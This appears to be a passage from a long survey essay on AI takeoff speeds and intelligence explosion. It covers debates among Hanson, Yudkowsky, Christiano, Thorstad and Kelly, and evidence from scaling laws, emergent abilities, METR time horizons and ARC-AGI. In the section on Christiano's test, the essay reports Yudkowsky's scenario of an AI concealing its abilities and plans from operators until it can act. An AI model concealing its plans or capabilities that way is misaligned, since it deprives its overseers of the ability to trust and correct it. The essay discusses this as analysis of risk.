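They also disagreed about whether minds improve through deep insights. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the knowledge, routines and tricks it holds. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could find many faults in its streets and subways and lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is good mostly because of the people already in it and what they do. If minds are like that, AI projects improve mainly by accumulating content, much of which they can copy or buy from one another. The whole industry might then grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead.

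Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced fifteen reasons Hanson had assembled against a local explosion. Several concern research. Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to system performance in sixty years of AI work, and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

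Hanson calls the general issue "lumpiness". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that no academic field advances in big lumps, judging by how often each paper is cited, and that most innovation consists of many small advances. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pointed out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology affected the figures much. But world output is a sum over thousands of industries, so a jump in one could easily go unnoticed in the total.

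Yudkowsky's best answer about content was that chimpanzees know things most people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, yet this extra content doesn't put them ahead in any field of science. Hanson replied that people owe their lead to a vast store of culture built up over perhaps a million years, and that a band of better-designed humans left alone in a forest would still lose to the civilisation outside it. The chimpanzee example can't settle the matter, because better brains and accumulating culture arrived together and we can't observe the effect of either alone.

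Language models later gave some support to each man's view. Hanson had said that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of humanity's content, and developers trained the models on an enormous amount of human writing. But he had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and those developers set out to do roughly that.

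Yudkowsky also complained that economists treat minds as sealed boxes, which become cheaper and more numerous but never faster or better designed. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the later debate, includes one of Yudkowsky's examples. Minds running a million times as fast as human ones would experience the time between Socrates's birth and Turing's death in 20.9 hours, and Yudkowsky asked whether their next generation of chips would still take them eighteen months. Alexander granted the point but added that, at such speeds, inputs other than thought would limit the pace of progress.

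This objection has some force against any forecast that extrapolates from past growth rates, and Hanson has only three transitions to extrapolate from. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, accepts that the trend exists but argues that no clear rule of inference extends it to AI. Hanson has largely kept his position. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a 2023 podcast with Hanania, he argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. But a firm can't redesign its employees' brains, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on redesigning the brain.

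Even if Hanson is right about sharing, the danger may remain. As Yudkowsky told him, it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outpace one another than to argue that all of them together will not outpace people.

### Christiano's intermediate steps

Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, which gave a testable definition of a slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Alexander, output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of 2.8 per cent a year. To double in four years it would have to grow by 19 per cent a year, and to double in one year by 100 per cent. So Christiano predicts several years of visibly abnormal change in the world before the change becomes extreme, though he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

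"Slow" is a slightly misleading word for this view. Christiano thinks AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds a superintelligence, whereas on the fast view the world might look fairly ordinary until then. He reasons that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a superintelligence would still be very powerful, and people would use it.

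He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it, and before that some AI will be poor at it but still useful. Suppose a breakthrough in AI takes 1,000 hours of human work, and better tools reduce that to 500 hours, then 100, then 10. A research staff of fixed size then makes breakthroughs twice as fast, then ten times, then a hundred times, provided that the machines keep up with their share. Machines are already doing nearly all the work by the time they take over the last human hours, so that final step changes little.

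In this view, AI could cross the feedback threshold without anyone noticing. Its own multiplication factor, k, might pass 1 on a particular day, meaning that it could keep improving without human help. But people would still be helping, as they had been the day before, so the combined pace of research would not change abruptly. As Alexander reads Christiano, the loop had already begun with Codex, an OpenAI system that helped programmers write code, and more broadly with economic progress in general.

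Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work like this, and that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce very different results. He is right about the long run. If each process starts from one improvement, the total at 0.999 never exceeds 1,000, while the total at 1.001 grows without limit. But after a thousand rounds the totals are only about 630 and 1,720. If a round takes an hour, a thousand rounds take six weeks, and the difference will soon be obvious. If a round takes a month, they take 83 years. So the objection succeeds only if rounds are short or the factor rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expects both, but crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee either.

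He also argued that the mediocre stage would be brief. In the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, people went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to put together an AI. He suggested that in AI, mediocre self-improvement might come a month before great self-improvement, or an hour before. Alexander tried a similar conversion. If 500 million years of evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. He rightly called the comparison very forced, since there is no known reason for the two histories to be proportional.

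Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing for another reason. A pile loses neutrons, but an AI keeps its improvements, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is "critical" in some sense. He preferred to ask whether breakthroughs come sooner and sooner. If Elon Musk could edit his own brain, he might take a year to find a change that made him slightly cleverer. That first breakthrough wouldn't show whether the next would take longer, because he had used up the easiest change, or less time, because he was now cleverer.

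### The pile and the *Flyer*

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post almost line by line in a chat channel, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript. Yudkowsky accepted that inventions have precursors. He said there was an almost critical nuclear pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. Physicists had built other nuclear systems too, but these produced little net power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before the *Flyer*, their first powered aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

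He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of the business. DeepMind's AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. He wrote that "there is always some step of the process" that is continuous, but the steps people care about may not be.

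These are good counterexamples to the claim that impact always tracks technology, but weaker evidence about what usually happens. Christiano could answer with chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually, though he counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Rationalists call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander thought both men were trying to avoid it but neither entirely succeeded.

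They also argued over the chimpanzee, an example Christiano admitted was awkward for his view. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unmade for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Companies that care about profit don't neglect such easy gains, and AI developers care a great deal about making their systems useful.

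Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general, whereas the brain that people evolved for chipping flint and outwitting one another could also build nuclear plants. He conceded that systems such as GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow" kind of generality that evolution never produced, and that developers were now deliberately looking for generality. But he saw no reason why the shallow kind should have years to transform the economy before somebody found the deep kind. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee example deserved less weight than Yudkowsky gave it. That seems right, though Christiano's reply removes a reason to expect a jump without showing that none will occur.

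Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the measure. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, but a superintelligence would not wait for their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities. If it could conceal 95 per cent of its plans from its operators, it would do nothing suspicious until it could conceal all of them, and then it could act. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. If he is right about regulation and concealment, the four-year doubling might never appear even if AI itself improved smoothly, so his objection weakens Christiano's test more than Christiano's view of the technology.

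Christiano offered to make gradualist predictions about anything measurable, including jobs, revenue and benchmark scores, and said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky could not propose a measure of his own. In the live conversation, the two struggled to find any forecast for the next few years on which they differed, because steady progress that ends in sudden death looks the same as any other steady progress until the last day. Months later they settled on a bet about when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. After the debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69 per cent, about four points lower than before. In a small survey of readers, the median response moved from the middle of the scale towards Yudkowsky's view.

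Gradual change can still be very quick. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Governments would be better off with four years' warning than with four days', but perhaps not by as much as the word "slow" implies.

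### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Christiano and Yudkowsky at least agree that AI improving AI leads to runaway growth. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough grounds for believing this. He grants that "general intelligence" means something and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

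Thorstad notes that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and twenty years even for a quantity that doubles every two years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. He points out that people once applied the same curve to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

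He gives five reasons for scepticism:

1. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.* Growth this fast, sustained for this long, is implausible before anyone looks at the details. A few suggestive considerations, or a proof that it is physically possible, are not enough.
2. *Good ideas become harder to find.* Research is like fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, as researchers have found with drugs, crops and computer chips. An artificial researcher may fish better, but it faces the same pond.
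3. *Bottlenecks.* One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast.
4. *Physical constraints.* The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Any other route to better AI will eventually run into limits of this sort.
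5. *Intelligence grows more slowly than the things that feed it.* Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each case, exponentially more computing power bought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

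Thorstad claims that these points put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and that people should give the prediction a low probability until that burden is met. He doesn't claim that they make an explosion impossible.

He then examines two attempts to meet it. Chalmers had defended his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also shifts from intelligence to skill at design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers.

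Thorstad thinks that some of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but prove little. An AI would benefit from reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has access to it and hasn't become superintelligent. Other scenarios, such as a single clever insight that leads straight to superintelligence, seem to him to restate the hope they are meant to support. Bostrom's steepest growth curve also depends on roughly constant human effort, but Thorstad replies that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

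Thorstad is right about the history, but the same figures allow a counter-argument. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their output had doubled whenever the chips did, it would have grown faster than the effort required. Thorstad can reply that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence, but that depends largely on how one measures intelligence. Chess players use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a better measure, but whether growth in intelligence is linear already depends on the choice of scale.

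The burden of proof is also less fixed than Thorstad suggests, because how extraordinary a claim looks depends on what it is compared with. He compares AI with other growth processes, most of which slow down. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that such comparisons mislead, because the brains doing the work stayed the same in every one of them. He also expected no sharp fall in returns just above the human level, because human thinking has so many obvious flaws to correct. Hanson replied that a person can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

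A more serious gap in Thorstad's case is that his reasons count heavily against Chalmers and Bostrom but less against someone who expects a short, steep rise that soon levels off. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. An AI ten times as productive as the best human researchers would fall far short of the singularity he argues against, but it might still be enough for much of what Yudkowsky fears.

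### Kelly's missing ladder

Kelly's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium, disputes the idea that there is any one thing called intelligence that could explode. Kelly objects that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a line, like loudness, when nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus along it. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and a pocket calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly argues that minds are mixtures of many abilities, so he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He adds that machines as a class can outdo the human body at every physical task, yet no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

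This is a fair criticism of much threshold writing, including the line from the village idiot to Einstein and every equation, Bostrom's included, in which one letter stands for intelligence. It weakens the underlying argument less. Thorstad, a critic of that argument, allows that its defenders may be able to restate it without general intelligence. They need only an AI that is good at designing AI. Yudkowsky defined a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as the few arrangements of car parts that make a working car. That definition doesn't require ranking animals on a single scale. One mind can also outclass another even if intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels' memory for acorns, for example, has never helped them against people. Kelly can still reply that designing AI takes many skills, which need not all improve together.

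Kelly makes four further objections. One is that human minds aren't general-purpose either. He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do nothing especially well, like a Swiss army knife. Yudkowsky's remark about flint and nuclear plants is a reply to this. General-purpose language models have also made Kelly's forecast that no AI would be general-purpose harder to defend.

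Kelly also argues that it matters whether a mind runs on silicon or on tissue. All computers are equivalent in principle, he says, but only if they have unlimited memory and time. In real time, human-like thought may need something like human tissue, and he jokes that the cheapest way to make that is to have a baby, which takes nine months. Bowden made much the same joke in 1962. Kelly may be right about the tissue, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require human-like thought. He himself expects silicon minds to think differently from people, and considers the difference their chief asset.

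Kelly also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, since no other physical quantity does, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. He found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, only that the resources going into it were. Even Kurzweil told him that each new level took an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly therefore expects a wide variety of new kinds of mind, like the burst of animal forms in the Cambrian period, rather than a chain reaction. Yudkowsky had already argued against placing humans at the top. If some smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, that creature would have built one first. Humans therefore probably have close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can exceed ours, but it doesn't show by how much.

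The remaining objection is to what Kelly calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that research on ageing has to wait for cells to age. He accepts that AI would speed up science considerably, but not that it would produce discoveries in a day. His examples come mostly from biology and physics, where experiments are slow. Much of AI research also depends on experiments, but they run on computers, so the objection applies there with less force.

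Kelly ends by admitting he could be wrong. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy. His own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create an even greater one.

### Where the positions part

- Will people have useful but weaker AI for years before they have overwhelmingly powerful AI? Christiano thinks they probably will. Yudkowsky thinks the interval could be very short.
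- Once AI does the research, will its growing ability outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements? Thorstad sees no good evidence that it will do so for long.
- How much time does one round of improvement take, and how much of that is waiting for chips and experiments?
- Can one project keep its discoveries to itself and stay ahead, or will they spread across the industry, as Hanson expects?
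- How much room is there above human ability in the skills that matter for building AI, and do those skills rise together?

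## Do AI abilities jump at a threshold or rise steadily?

If minds have a capability threshold, there should be evidence of it by now. Yudkowsky looked for that evidence in the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but every species in between is extinct. AI developers have since built a long series of models, most somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers can test these directly.

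### Three times the neurons

Neuroscience supports the first half of Yudkowsky's argument, that the human brain is an enlarged ape brain. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, based on counts of cell nuclei in samples from dissolved brains. An ordinary primate brain enlarged to human size would have roughly that many. Chimpanzees have perhaps 28 billion.

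Researchers still disagree about the relative size of the human prefrontal cortex, which people rely on for planning. *No Relative Expansion of the Number of Prefrontal Neurons* (Gabi, Neves and colleagues, 2016) found that it holds about 8 per cent of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) measured volume instead, and found that its share of the cortex is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Neither result suggests that humans have an organ that other primates lack.

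It is harder to show that the enlargement brought a sudden change in ability. With only two species to compare, a smooth curve fits the data as well as a step does. The intermediate forms left tools, and *The Revolution That Wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) argues that the African record shows no sudden arrival of modern behaviour. Pigments, fine blades, fishing and long-distance exchange appear at scattered sites over more than 200,000 years.

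The timing also favours Hanson's explanation over Yudkowsky's. Hanson credits accumulated culture, which people can pass on accurately through language. Nearly all of the progress from caves to skyscrapers took place in the last 10,000 years, when by Yudkowsky's own account brains hardly changed.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause. On social learning, communication and reading intentions, the children got about three-quarters of the trials right and the apes about a third. Because the children were so young, the experiment cannot rule out a human advantage in reasoning that develops later.

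Henrich (2015) added evidence about adults in *The Secret of Our Success*. The explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where the Yandruwandha people knew how to live. They had normal human brains but lacked the local knowledge of how to prepare a toxic fern to eat.

A defender of the threshold model can reply that learning from others is itself an ability of brains. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when each generation began to add more knowledge than it lost. But AI has already made much of that particular jump, because developers train models on human writing.

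### What scaling laws predict

The case for smooth progress in AI starts with scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute, the computing power that goes into training:

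loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11 per cent again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the minimum error, which remains because no model of this kind can predict some parts of text. Neither formula contains a sudden jump. Developers use such curves to forecast how good a model will be before they build it.

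However, loss is an imperfect stand-in for ability, because a forecaster can know the next model's loss to a decimal place without knowing what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

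OpenAI's figures also contain a sharp bend. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss (the log of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

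This apparent threshold may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, this first stage of training. Once the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused compute. This account fits the timing, though gw presents it only as the hypothesis that other explanations must improve on.

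Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on two broader measures of ability, indices that combine scores from many tests. Neither index has a break at the time corresponding to the bend in the loss. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and the underlying model's loss does not measure this.

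By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the gains in that period came from later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass some check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the general point that loss does not reflect this stage. So ability rose for years while OpenAI's loss barely moved, and when loss later dropped, ability stayed on trend. The shape of a loss curve, smooth or bent, is therefore weak evidence about whether ability jumps.

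### Emergent abilities and the scoring of tests

A more direct search for thresholds began in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger ones had it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models of many sizes scored close to zero, but the 13-billion-parameter model did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives other examples, including multi-step reasoning and specialised coding.

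Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92 per cent of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

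A simple calculation reproduces the effect. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing the task is p^100.

| Steps right, on average, out of 100 | Chance that all 100 are right | Longest task with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95 | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99 | 37% | 69 steps |
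| 99.5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9 | 90% | 693 steps |

The same improvement in a model can look gradual or sudden depending on how it is scored, and neither way of scoring is mistaken. A tester who gives partial credit may see the model's score rise from 90 to 99.9 percent, while one who counts only finished tasks sees the model go from useless to reliable.

This shows that results can jump without a jump inside the model. Critics of the threshold model sometimes treat that as settling the question, but a customer who needs a working program, or a laboratory that wants an AI to run an experiment unattended, cares about finished tasks. If AI research consists of long chains of steps, a few rounds of steady improvement could take AI from occasionally helping researchers to replacing them. Christiano expects years of useful but weaker AI, but that period might then be short in AI research, the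 field that matters most for feedback.

The calculation also suggests that a last missing part could be the ability to correct errors. If a model that errs on one step in 100 learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, its uncorrected errors fall to one in 1,000. Its chance of finishing the task rises from 37 to 90 per cent, though it is no better at any step on the first attempt. The gain would be just as steep if ordinary software did the checking.

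Later work supports part of the 2022 claim. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites experiments by Du and colleagues, who plotted scores against loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a particular value, then improved. This happened even under measures that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it.

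*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes another kind of jump that remains under smoother scoring. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies near the critical size learn a task and others do not. The average over many copies rises gradually, which hides this split. The survey also reports evidence against loss as the controlling variable: two models had the same perplexity but behaved very differently on new kinds of data.

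Other explanations for sudden jumps don't require a threshold in general ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the proposal that larger models are predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that further training helps them follow instructions. A model might then suddenly pass a test because it could now work out the task from the prompt.

Even the well-supported jumps happen one task at a time, as when a model learns to add three-digit numbers. The threshold model requires many abilities to improve sharply together, or one ability whose absence holds all the others back. Separate jumps on thousands of tasks, each at its own scale, would add up to a fairly smooth rise in general ability. Christiano could therefore be right about the overall trend even if Schaeffer and his co-authors are wrong about some tasks.

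### How long a task AI can finish

METR has tried to measure that trend in a unit that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where nobody has a reliable time, use an expert's estimate.
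3. Run each AI system on the tasks, usually six times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The result is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's working time, and the AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

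In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with less than fourfold at the long-run rate.

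This growth is very fast, but so far it does not fit the pattern expected from a capability threshold. Adding the last missing part should make the horizon leap far above its trend, whereas each record has been reasonably close to what recent progress would suggest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt reported somewhat faster progress than before but no very large jumps.

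Forecasters have since guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests had so few long tasks. That range is too wide to rule out a jump.

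Measuring ability by time horizon can also produce jumps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, which would look like crossing a threshold to anyone who saw only the horizon. The next tenfold increase can then require much more improvement.

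METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while one plausible kind of error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

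But the pace of progress has clearly increased, and defenders of the threshold might see this as the start of a runaway. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. Doubling times have shortened since then, which weakens this evidence against a runaway.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The assessment relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

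*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, offers another reading. It compares the laboratories on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the two broad indices that did not bend when OpenAI's loss did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If each laboratory sped up once, Anthropic might simply have adopted the same technique later, and AI-assisted research would not be needed to explain the change. Both readings describe a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump in ability.

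Critics say that the whole series overstates AI's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies to estimate how long a task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates derived from METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal's account of the same analysis, the real figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

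METR has long acknowledged part of the problem, which is that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and its human testers know no more about the project than a new employee would. The company data are a better guide to everyday usefulness. They put AI abilities at a lower level, but that does not make the rise any less smooth. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, AI abilities may rise rapidly on tests but only modestly in actual work.

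### Sudden rises on ARC-AGI

The best evidence for a jump comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet started to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few worked examples on coloured grids, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal.

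| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | no early score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The early scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Mowshowitz reports the November scores in two posts from that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

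Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in large steps over eighteen months, rather than jumping straight from failure to mastery. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54 per cent a month later.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder for gradualists to explain, because models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in only eight months, while people could solve all of it from the start. The jump is partly due to how people build such tests. A designer who wants a test to last keeps the problems that current models fail, so the first scores are bound to be near zero, even if the models were already close to succeeding.

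The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version and 100 per cent on the adapted one, which makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of the model's overall intelligence. The difference does fit the idea that a small missing part can hold back a capable system. Neither result shows whether the models' other abilities rose equally fast, and the broad indices suggest that they did not.

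### No single human level

Test results now support Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for AI to reach human level on one particular day, though both sides often talk as if it will.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people. Some involve counting mugs in a photograph or saying which way an arrow points. They kept only questions that at least one of a panel of AI models got wrong, and discarded groups of questions if fewer than three out of four people could solve the original version.

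The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt. Individual people, working without calculators or other aids, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. On average, the best models therefore already score above human level on tasks chosen to expose their weaknesses.

The averages don't show that people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic puzzles, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Models almost never failed at logical deduction, where people were weakest, but they often miscounted objects. About 73 per cent of their wrong answers came from misreading an image. The way the questions were selected exaggerates the models' weaknesses, but the five models used in writing the exam had the same order of strengths on the larger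 pool of 315 original questions.

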